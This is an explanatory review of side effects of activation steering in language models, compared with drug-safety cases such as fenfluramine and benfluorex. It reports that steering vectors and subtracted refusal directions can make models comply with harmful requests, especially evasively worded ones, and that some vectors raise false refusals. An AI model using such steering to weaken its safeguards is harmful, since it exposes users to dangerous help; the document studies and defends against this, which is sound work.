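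The direction of an effect between two behaviours can also depend on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has more room for caveats, while a model that admits uncertainty tends to end its answer there. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. A stricter test of each opposite-sign pair confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 that could be tested in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

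Such pairs are one reason why similarity between steering vectors predicts side effects poorly. The usual measure of it is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\lVert v_A \rVert\,\lVert v_B \rVert}$$

The score gives the same prediction for both effects, so when they have opposite signs, it must get one of them wrong. If steering A raises B by 0.4 points and steering B lowers A by 0.3, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.05, which wrongly implies almost no effect in either direction. A more elaborate similarity score has the same problem if it also ignores which behaviour is steered.

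### Predicting side effects before steering

To get round this, the researchers kept the steering vector for the steered behaviour but used a probe to represent the measured behaviour. A probe is a set of weights that estimates from the model's activations how strongly an answer shows a behaviour.

They trained the probes on between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model, using activations from four or five layers after the point where steering would take place. From the same answers they fitted a linear map, $W$, which estimates the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one. Applying the map to a steering vector gives an estimate of what the vector will have become by the later layer. The probe then converts this into a predicted effect:

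$$\text{effect of steering A on B} \approx (W v_A) \cdot r_B$$

where $r_B$ is the probe for behaviour B.

A toy model with two numbers per token shows how this can give the two effects opposite signs. Suppose that, by the later layer, the vector for A has become (2, 1) and the vector for B has become (1, 3). The probes are (1, −1) for A and (−1, 3) for B. Steering A is then predicted to raise B, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1, while steering B is predicted to lower A, since 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2.

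To test the method, the researchers predicted side effects without using the measured cross-effects of the behaviour in question. They flagged the 10% of effects that the method predicted would be largest. The method got the sign right for 68% of these in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right for between 50% and 58%.

However, cosine similarity did almost as well on this test, scoring 66%, 75% and 67% on the effects it flagged, and the difference could easily be chance. Its failure on opposite-sign pairs probably lowers its score only slightly here, because those effects tend to be smaller than most significant ones. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects, where its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The new method also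 works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

With a correlation below 0.4, the forecast flagged only about a fifth of the largest tenth of measured effects. It gave the right sign for at least 90% of those it flagged, so a flagged effect deserves attention, but the absence of a flag is no evidence of safety. A popular shortcut, checking a vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction, did even worse and gave no useful indication of how steering would change refusals.

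The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour for only 5% to 15%. Some behaviours shift under many different vectors, so listing the behaviours that had moved most under other vectors was better than the forecast at finding the largest effects. Such a list requires earlier steering experiments on the same model, but anyone who steers a model regularly will accumulate them.

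Previous experiments also help with the ranking. For a new steered behaviour, copying the side effects of the most similar vector already measured gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, higher than the forecast's in all three models. Drug developers can use the H1 result similarly, since they know from older drugs what tight binding to that receptor tends to do. The forecast is most useful for the first few vectors in a new model.

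### Whether a prompt would do less damage

None of this shows whether steering is worth its side effects, because there may be a less disruptive way to get the same behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods for making a model's answers express a given concept, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the methods were forms of activation steering, and the others included prompting and further training. The full set contained 500 concepts.

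A language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers also measured eleven possible side effects: fluency, relevance to the question, obedience to exact instructions, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They divided each loss by the measure's full range, counting improvements as negative losses, and averaged the eleven results to get a composite score. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

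One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength for each token. At its best overall setting, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The main prompting method placed a written instruction before the user's question. No form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt without causing more side effects.

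The result could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so the researchers tried a million random sets of weights. When every combination of weights was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws for each model no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

This result doesn't show that prompting is best for everyone. The prompt was tested at only one strength, and some steering methods could express the concept more strongly if the user accepted more damage. The task may also have favoured prompting, because a model trained to follow instructions can easily mention a topic on request. A test of honesty, or of a behaviour that the model resists, might give a different result. Still, anyone proposing to steer a model should first show that a well-written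 prompt isn't enough.

Simple vectors did worse than learned methods. DiffMean, which uses the averaging method described earlier, had some of the largest losses relative to its effect. The gap was larger for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than for prompts in English. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B and show changes on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept: English | Gain in concept: other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Loss of relevance: other languages |
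|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

With DiffMean steering, the model expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but its answers lost more than twice as much relevance. Someone who tested only the target behaviour would have concluded that the vector transferred perfectly.

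Some vectors had beneficial side effects at low strengths, raising Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the researchers reversed those vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. The improvement therefore depended on the vector's direction, since the reversed vectors should also have helped if any slight disturbance did. The paper suggests that the concept a vector represents is entangled with the tested ability in the model, which would also explain why the same vector can help with one task and harm another.

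The eleven measures also ranked the steering methods differently, especially in the smaller model. Refusal of harmless requests stood out most clearly, correlating weakly or negatively with most of the other measures. A method that preserves knowledge and fluency may still make a model refuse too many harmless requests.

### Choosing a test panel

A panel of tests for steering should begin with harms serious enough to test for whatever the vector's purpose, as regulators do with the hERG channel for drugs. These harms include false statements on subjects where users will act on the answer, and help with dangerous requests. The panel should then cover behaviours that shift under many vectors, which on present evidence include initiative, the number of examples, the depth of explanation and brevity. These behaviours are easy to measure, and a change in them can explain several other results.

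The rest of the panel depends on the vector. Drug developers often test proteins closely related to the intended target, and the equivalent here is to test behaviours that people could easily confuse with the target. For a vector meant to reduce flattery, these would include rudeness, needless disagreement and loss of warmth. Researchers can use a forecast to add behaviours to this list, but they shouldn't use it to remove any, because it misses most of the large effects.

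Testers should check for each behaviour on the list using prompts that could plausibly elicit it, in the languages and kinds of conversation that users will bring. They should give the same prompts to the unsteered model and to a model with a written instruction aimed at the same goal. Without the instructed model, they can't tell whether a side effect comes from steering or from the target behaviour itself. A model told to be brief will also give fewer examples, for instance, so a drop in examples under steering may come from brevity itself.

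Testing a vector at the scale of the 67-behaviour study is manageable, because it takes about 1,900 answers and a tester can score the same answers for every behaviour. Some drug companies run a small panel of tests on many candidates and a larger one on those that pass, and the same approach would suit someone choosing between several vectors. With 67 behaviours and a threshold of one in twenty, about three will seem to change by chance, so surprising results are worth repeating on new prompts.

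Testers should report each measure separately. If a vector cut one of eleven measures by 44 percentage points and didn't change the others, the average loss would be only 4 points. Testers should also read steered and unsteered answers side by side without knowing which is which, because every published panel contains only the behaviours its makers thought of, and a reader may notice a change in one they missed.

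## Checking whether steering weakens a model's refusals

Fenfluramine suppressed appetite but also damaged some patients' heart valves, which measuring their weight could not have revealed. Similarly, a steering vector may produce the intended behaviour and also make the model more likely to help with dangerous requests. Tests of the target behaviour would usually miss this because they seldom include such requests.

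### How the heart damage came to light

In 1997, doctors described heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken fenfluramine with another diet drug and had no history of heart problems. Fenfluramine and the closely related dexfenfluramine were taken off the market that year. Researchers later traced the damage to the serotonin 5-HT2B receptor. The body converts fenfluramine into norfenfluramine, which activates this receptor and makes connective-tissue cells multiply. Plaques form on the valves, which no longer close properly and let blood leak backwards. Pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, also activates 5-HT2B and causes the same disease. In rats, a drug that blocks the receptor prevented the damage.

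Benfluorex, a derivative of fenfluramine, had been sold since 1976 for overweight people with diabetes and was often used to suppress appetite. The body turns both drugs into norfenfluramine, yet benfluorex stayed on sale in France for twelve years after fenfluramine was withdrawn, with about 300,000 users a year. In *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010) searched one hospital's records for patients with a leaking mitral valve and found 27 whose leak had no known cause. Nineteen of them had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of 54 similar patients whose leaks had a known cause. The nurses who asked about drug use didn't know which group a patient was in. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and dexfenfluramine use, the odds of having used benfluorex were about 17 times as high in the unexplained cases, though the plausible range was 3.5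 to 83.

A randomised trial, reported in *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* (Derumeaux, Ernande and colleagues, 2012), gave stronger evidence. It mainly compared how well benfluorex and pioglitazone, another diabetes drug, lowered blood sugar, but its designers added heart scans because they knew of a case report of valve damage. The 846 patients took one of the drugs for a year, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Two experts, who also didn't know, compared each patient's scans from before and after. They found new or worse valve leaks in 82 of the 310 benfluorex patients with usable scans and 33 of the 305 on pioglitazone. For the aortic valve alone, the numbers were 42 and 3.

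Almost all the new leaks were of the mildest grade, and none came with clinical signs. Slightly fewer patients had serious adverse events on benfluorex (32) than on pioglitazone (37), so a trial that relied on reports of illness would have missed the harm. Scans of the benfluorex patients alone would also have been hard to interpret, because 84% of all patients had some valve abnormality at the start. The French authorities withdrew the drug in November 2009, partly because of the trial's early results.

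### What the 2026 audits found

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether vectors made for other purposes interfere with these refusals. They used the averaging method to build nine vectors, for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and added them to Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Another language model judged the answers. The most relevant measure here is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely.

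Steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points when the requests were plainly worded. The same vectors raised compliance by up to 57 points, or lowered it by up to 50, when the wording was designed to get around refusals. In the Qwen family, compliance changed more in the larger models than in the smaller ones, even though the larger models started from lower rates. All of these models are small by present standards, but that trend is no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size.

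A vector's name was a poor guide to its effect. The sycophancy vector generally raised harmful compliance, which makes sense because it makes a model more agreeable. But the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Lower harmful compliance isn't always an improvement. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply raised false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The self-awareness vector raised harmful compliance and reduced false refusals.

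Reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects, which suggests that the direction of the push matters, not just the disturbance. Li and colleagues' evidence that the models kept their general abilities is weaker than they suggest. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama 2's score fell by up to 8.5 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's largest change was a 12.3-point rise. Gemma scored 22% without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

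A later study from the same group, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), found the problem in a newer Llama model. Steering at strength 1 raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.0% to 26.8% in Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three vectors and seven kinds of prompt. Even a vector for shortening answers raised harmful compliance by 8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B.

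Reversing the vectors mostly lowered harmful compliance in the Qwen models, but in Llama-3.1-8B, steering in either direction could raise it. One possible explanation is that almost any disturbance weakens this model's refusals. Steering it with random vectors would test this.

### Whether overlap with refusal explains the effect

Researchers estimate a model's "refusal direction" by averaging its activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each steering vector. With plainly worded requests, the correlation between this similarity and the change in harmful compliance ranged from −0.78 to −0.96 across the six models, so vectors pointing away from refusal tended to make the models comply more. With one kind of evasive wording, the correlation was −0.92 or stronger in five models, but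 the smallest Qwen model showed no relation.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the 67-behaviour study described earlier, found almost no such relation. It correlated overlap with measured refusals, so the expected correlation was positive. Three analyses of 26 vectors in Gemma-3-4B gave correlations of 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05. A sample of 26 vectors can't rule out a modest relation, but a true correlation near 0.9 would almost never produce results this low.

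The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The 67-behaviour study averaged over all its sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline requests, and it didn't test evasive wording. Wording can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues found a strong correlation with plain wording too. However, their requests were clearly harmful rather than borderline.

The choice of vectors also matters. Li and colleagues' nine vectors fell into two groups, one pointing towards refusal and the other away from it. A straight line can fit two well-separated groups closely even if overlap with refusal predicts little within either group. The vectors in the 67-behaviour study were mostly for ordinary assistant behaviours, such as using analogies. If they all overlapped with refusal to a similar degree, a relation would be hard to detect.

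The studies also used different models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions raised refusals strongly in Llama models and less in Gemma models. But the older Gemma model in Li and colleagues' audit showed a correlation of −0.93, so the model family alone doesn't explain the conflict. There may also be more than one direction to measure. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers have controlled refusal with a single direction, while others have found several independent ones.

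Li and colleagues' own follow-up partly reconciles the two findings. They removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it, which left no overlap with their refusal direction. This reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest. The vectors therefore kept most of their effect even with no measured overlap. Overlap could predict the harm well while causing only a small part of it, if it tends to occur alongside the main cause, just as antipsychotics that bind tightly to H1 tend to bind to other suspect receptors. A large overlap is still a reason for concern, but a vector with little overlap may also weaken refusals.

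To resolve the conflict, researchers could run both sets of vectors on the same models with harmful, evasively worded and borderline requests. They should first match the vectors by the size of their effect rather than by length. If the relation appears only with harmful requests, the prompts explain the conflict. If it appears only with Li and colleagues' vectors, the choice of vectors does. Researchers could then test causation more directly than by correlation if they made several versions of one vector that differ only in their overlap.

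### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Since taking out the standard refusal direction did so little, Li and Kasneci let an optimisation procedure find a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, changes the steering vector $v$ to

$$v^* = c\,\bigl(v - (r \cdot v)\,r\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the learned direction, with length 1, and $c$ restores the vector's original length. In a toy model with two numbers per token, suppose the vector is (3, 4) and $r$ is (0, 1). Removing $r$ leaves (3, 0), and restoring the length gives (5, 0).

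CAST adjusts $r$ until the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered one to start refusing harmful requests, subject to two limits. The output must stay close to what the original vector produced on prompts that elicit the target behaviour, and the model must not become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Whenever a trial direction breaks a limit, CAST raises the penalty for breaking it.

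The table gives average harmful compliance at strength 1, over three vectors and seven kinds of prompt.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the original effect on the target behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B, and slightly exceeded it in the other two models. Li and Kasneci suggest the harmful component had been working against the target behaviour. At least part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. As the toy example shows, restoring the vector's length enlarges whatever remains.

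Both limits were necessary. When the researchers dropped them for the corrigibility vector in Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals rose by 50 points. Harmful compliance fell slightly below its unsteered level, so anyone checking only that measure would have chosen this version as the best.

CAST also worked on three kinds of evasive wording that the researchers had kept out of its training. Averaged over the three behaviours, harmful compliance never rose more than 5 points above the unsteered rate. But at strength 1.5, three times the strength used in training, the corrected corrigibility vector raised harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B by 12.5 points on one kind of prompt, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

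The harmful component also varies from vector to vector. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for three behaviours and removed the average from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B. This reduced the increase in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas removing a direction learned for that vector brought compliance below its unsteered level. Each new vector therefore needs its own correction, which takes about 90 minutes on one high-end processor for the smaller models.

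The correction doesn't remove other side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original vectors lowered scores on a mathematics test by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones by 6.2 to 7.2.

### Changing the model that receives the vector

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead replace the feedforward step at the steered layer with a transcoder, a network that does the same job using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. While training it, they steer the model towards corrigibility with a temporary vector. The training rewards more corrigible answers and penalises changes in how the steered model responds to harmful requests. It also penalises any change in the model's output when steering is off. They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and make a new one with an existing steering method.

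They tested the result on 1,073 harmful requests from three collections that they had not used in training. With vectors optimised only for corrigibility, the replacement cut harmful compliance from 42.5% to 14.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.1-8B also complied less, and the average probability it gave to the corrigible answer rose from 74% to 85%. Vectors made by averaging also became safer in all three models, but some kept their effect on corrigibility better than others.

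This protection covers only what the trainer includes. Yu and colleagues' training penalises changes that steering causes on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, so it doesn't directly prevent false refusals. They also tested only one target behaviour, at one strength. The replacement stays in place when steering is off, so earlier safety tests of the original model no longer strictly apply.

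Of the two methods, CAST is more like redesigning a drug so that it no longer activates 5-HT2B. Its success suggests that much of the harm is like an off-target effect, because a vector can keep its intended effect without causing it. But a chemist can measure whether a new molecule activates the receptor, while someone using CAST can only check the model's behaviour on a sample of prompts. Yu and colleagues' method is more like protecting the heart valve, as the receptor blocker did in rats.

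Benfluorex also shows why a changed molecule still needs testing in the body. The body turned it into the same harmful substance that it makes from fenfluramine. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility for steering, that later layers might recreate a refusal-related change that researchers had removed from the vector. Inspecting the corrected vector wouldn't reveal this, but testing the model's answers could.

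### Testing refusals before using a vector

A refusal test needs plainly worded harmful requests, evasively worded ones from an established benchmark, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Testers should report harmful compliance and false refusals together, because a model can improve on either by getting worse on the other. They should test every steering strength that users will be able to set, including negative ones, and repeat the test after any change to the model, the vector or the layer.

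The essential comparison is with the unsteered model, just as the benfluorex trial compared that drug with pioglitazone. Testing random vectors matched for effect can show whether the steering vector's particular direction is responsible for weakening refusals. If the random vectors weaken refusals as much, removing a component from the steering vector is unlikely to help, and the tester should try a lower strength or another layer.

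Small tests can easily miss rare failures. If a steered model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, it could still comply with about 3% of such requests in general. Detecting a rise in the compliance rate from 2% to 4% with 80% reliability takes roughly 1,100 requests for each version of the model, or fewer if both versions answer the same ones. Running these requests takes an afternoon, whereas the benfluorex trial needed 846 patients and a year of treatment.

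## Finding a strength that works without damaging the model

A steering vector may have almost no effect at one strength and leave the model repeating itself at four times that strength. Doctors who prescribe antipsychotics also have to find a dose between too little and too much, and brain scans have shown unusually clearly where those limits are.

### The dopamine D2 window

Arakawa and colleagues describe early PET studies of patients who were responding to treatment. Every drug except clozapine occupied more than 70% of the D2 receptors in the striatum. Movement side effects such as stiffness and tremor became common above 80% occupancy.

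Scanning only patients who respond can't show how much D2 occupancy a response requires. Two later double-blind studies gave better evidence. In one, 70% occupancy was associated with a 50% fall in symptom scores. In the other, the threshold was 65% for a response and 78% for movement side effects. Pharmacologists call the range between these thresholds the therapeutic window. For D2 it runs from about 65% to 80%, and a recent review, *The LAI–Oral Antipsychotic Efficacy–Effectiveness Paradox in Schizophrenia*, still gives those figures.

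Drug developers use the window to choose doses. For the antipsychotic paliperidone, researchers scanned 13 patients taking 3 to 15 mg a day and estimated that 6 to 9 mg would give 70 to 80% occupancy. Japan later approved 6 to 12 mg.

Aripiprazole doesn't fit the occupancy window. At 10 mg a day it occupies more than 80% of D2 receptors, yet it seldom causes stiffness or tremor. It is a partial agonist, so some signalling continues. The upper limit therefore seems to depend on how much signalling is lost. Occupancy is a good measure of that loss only for drugs that block the receptor completely.

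The scanning studies were small. *Antipsychotic dose, dopamine D2 receptor occupancy and extrapyramidal side-effects* (Siafis, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 110 trials with 37,193 participants, though most of the trials lasted only a few weeks. To check the window, it estimated occupancy from the dose for six drugs that block D2 and combined 68 trials with 17,396 participants. Compared with placebo, the odds of movement side effects were 1.22 times as high at 60% occupancy, 1.73 times at 80% and 2.96 times at 90%. If 5% of patients on placebo had these effects, about 6%, 8% and 13% of patients on the drug would have them at those three levels.

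Above about 6 mg a day, the antipsychotics haloperidol and risperidone work no better on average but cause more movement problems.

Siafis and colleagues had low confidence in the occupancy results because the same dose produces different occupancy in different people. Occupancy also doesn't fully explain the risk. At an estimated 87% occupancy, haloperidol multiplied the odds by 4.7 and risperidone by 3.3. Quetiapine and sertindole carried a negligible risk at every dose tested.

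### Why each extra milligram adds less

The relation between dose and occupancy follows from how drugs bind. Drug molecules attach to free receptors at a rate that depends on the drug's concentration and the number of free receptors. They detach at a rate that depends on the number of occupied ones. When the two rates balance, the ratio of occupied to free receptors is proportional to the concentration. If the concentration is in turn proportional to the dose $D$, that ratio equals $D/D_{50}$, where $D_{50}$ is the dose that occupies half the receptors. The occupied share of all receptors is then

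$$\text{occupancy} = \frac{D}{D + D_{50}}$$

*Neuroimaging Techniques in Differentiating Parkinson’s Disease from Drug-Induced Parkinsonism* (Rissardo and Caprara, 2023) gives 60% occupancy for 5 mg of olanzapine a day and 83% for 20 mg. Putting the first figure into the formula gives 0.6 = 5/(5 + $D_{50}$), so $D_{50}$ is about 3.3 mg. The formula then predicts 20/(20 + 3.3), or 86%, for the higher dose, close to the reported 83%. Doubling that dose to 40 mg would raise the predicted occupancy only to 92%. These calculations illustrate the shape of the curve and are not dosing advice.

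Differences between patients or errors in the scans could explain the small gap. Real curves may also level off below 100%. *An open-label, positron emission tomography study of the striatal D2/D3 receptor occupancy* reports an estimated maximum for brexpiprazole, another antipsychotic, of 89% in one part of the striatum and 95% in another. The general shape is still well supported. *EANM perspective on clinical PET and SPECT imaging in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* lists a study of 32 patients on olanzapine or risperidone in which occupancy followed this kind of curve as blood levels of the drug rose.

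Even where the curve is flat, a small rise in occupancy can greatly reduce the number of free receptors. Going from 80% to 90% occupancy halves it. If normal movement depends on the signalling that remains, this may be why the risk climbs so quickly in that range.

### How a large vector crowds out everything else

Steering produces a similar curve for a different reason. Most language models normalise a copy of the residual stream before each attention or feedforward step, rescaling it to a standard size. The step's result therefore depends mainly on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length.

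Suppose a token's residual stream $h$ has length 10, and the steering vector $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. Adding $v$ at strength $\alpha$ gives a vector of length $\sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}$, by Pythagoras. Rescaling that vector to length 1 leaves these shares:

$$\text{share of } v = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}} \qquad \text{share of } h = \frac{10}{\sqrt{100 + \alpha^2}}$$

| Strength | Share of the steering vector | Share of the original content |
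|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The squares of the two shares add up to 1. Between strengths of 20 and 40, the vector's share rises by only 0.08, so its effect seems to have nearly levelled off, but the original content loses almost half of its remaining share.

Once a drug has blocked every D2 receptor, its effect on them stops growing, and the cell's other receptor types still carry their own signals unless the higher dose blocks them too. A language model, by contrast, carries the subject of the question, the words already written and the grammar of the sentence in a single vector. As the steering vector $v$ grows, normalisation shrinks all of these together, and the share taken up by $v$ levels off only because almost nothing else is left.

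In real models, unlike in this example, a token's residual stream usually has some component along $v$ before steering, and later layers can add back some of the lost content. But those layers compute from the rescaled copy, so what they add doesn't grow with the steering strength and may be small compared with a very large vector.

### Scaling strength to the activations

The shares in the table depend on the ratio of the strength to the length of $h$. At a layer where the residual stream has length 50, a strength of 10 would give the vector a share of 0.20 instead of 0.71. A strength that works at one layer or in one model may therefore be too weak or too strong in another.

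The best steering strength can vary widely between models. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used vectors of length 1 to steer 11 Qwen and Gemma models towards the correct category for a hospital discharge note. The best strength was 3 in one model and 100 in seven others. Since 100 was the highest strength they tried, the best value for those seven could be higher. The paper describes the effect as rising and then falling in every model, but at the layers chosen for these seven, the effect was greatest at 100.

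*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by multiplying the strength by the length of each token's own residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. A strength of 0.5 then adds a vector half as long as $h$, whatever the layer or model. If $\hat{v}$ is perpendicular to $h$, a strength of 1 always gives it a share of 0.71. The paper tests strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

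The single-neuron method described earlier is simpler. It uses one fixed push, whose relative strength is its length divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

Steering strength also needs to be corrected for the length of the vector. In *Genesis Steering*, refusal vectors built from different datasets ranged in length from 2.8 to 5.9 in Tülu-3-8B, but pushes of similar size were usually enough to change the model's answers. Without rescaling, the longer vectors would have seemed more potent, much as a tablet seems stronger when it contains more of the same drug.

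Scaled strengths can still have unequal effects, but they give a sensible place to start searching.

### How quickly the usable range ends

The dose curves in *Genesis Steering* show both ends of the range. The researchers added a refusal vector to make Tülu-3-8B refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make the model comply with harmful ones. Neither change is a sensible goal for a product, but both are easy to count. Each row of the table covers 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, and "looping" means the answer repeats itself.

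| Dose | Harmless requests refused | Looping | Harmful requests answered | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | 3% | |
| 2 | 3% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 38% | 1% |
| 6 | 99% | 9% | 79% | 0% |
| 8 | 95% | 81% | 91% | 27% |
| 10 | | | 62% | 78% |
| 12 | | | 26% | 100% |

An answer can count in both columns, because the model may refuse and then keep repeating the refusal. Doses 6 and 8 would have scored about equally on a test that counted only refusals.

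For harmless requests, almost the whole effect appears between doses 2 and 6, and the text becomes incoherent by dose 8. Someone who cut the dose from 6 to 3 to be safe would probably lose most of the effect. The range also depends on the prompts. On a set of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, the model refused 97% at dose 4 and looped on 23% at dose 6.

A random vector of the same length had much less effect on both refusals and looping. It left refusals of the ordinary requests at 1% up to dose 8 and caused looping in at most 5% of answers. On the harmful requests, it caused no looping at dose 10, while the refusal vector caused looping in 78% of answers. Crowding out can't fully explain this difference, since a random vector of equal length should take up about as much of the normalised residual stream. Later layers evidently react more strongly to the refusal direction, so the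 direction that makes a vector effective may also make it damaging at a lower dose.

Looping is easy to spot, but subtler damage can come first. One way to look for it is cross-entropy, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. Researchers often report perplexity, $e^H$, instead. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and at 0.25 it would be 4.

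*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures the cross-entropy of the steered model's text under the unsteered model. With two of the three steering methods tested, cross-entropy was lowest near the strength that worked best. With the third, strengths of 4 or more lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when the target was compassion. When the target was honesty, reply length stayed stable but cross-entropy rose. Testers therefore need to measure both length and cross-entropy. They also need a separate check for looping, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and may lower the cross-entropy.

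### Setting a limit on lost ability

A model can also lose knowledge or reasoning while its text still reads well. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the strength that changed behaviour most without exceeding a fixed loss of ability. The study steered the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied, each in both directions, in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which gave 56 cases.

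For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering changed it most. He then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, covering general knowledge, science and common sense. A strength qualified only if accuracy fell by no more than a set limit (1, 3 or 5 percentage points) on all three tests, even at the worse end of the 95% confidence interval. Raj picked the qualifying strength with the largest effect, or zero if none helped. He then tested that choice, unchanged, on new questions.

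| Permitted loss | Cases with a strength other than zero | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a case had to keep a clear effect on behaviour and stay within the permitted loss on every ability test. Steering raised the average probability of the intended answer almost as much on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for tuning (0.125). With a permitted loss of 1 point, 23 of the 24 cases kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

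Some of those failures may be due to chance. Suppose steering changes 60 of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The model's overall accuracy is unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1 to +1 point, so the model only just passes or fails a 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is sensitive to this kind of uncertainty. Enforcing a 1-point limit reliably would take many more questions.

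Raj used three controls to test whether the effect on behaviour came from the vector's direction. In the first, he replaced each steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In the second, he built vectors from the original examples after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as showing the behaviour. In the third, he adjusted random vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The average effect of each control in each model was between −0.011 and 0.014, while the real vectors averaged 0.124 overall, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the change in behaviour. But the controls measured only the target behaviour, so they don't show whether the lost ability came from the direction or the size of the push.

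Strengths that passed the three ability tests could still damage other abilities. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and it tended to rise more at higher relative strengths. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average loss is concerning because it was more than three times the 3-point limit. Mathematics may suffer more than multiple-choice questions because a solution takes many steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result.

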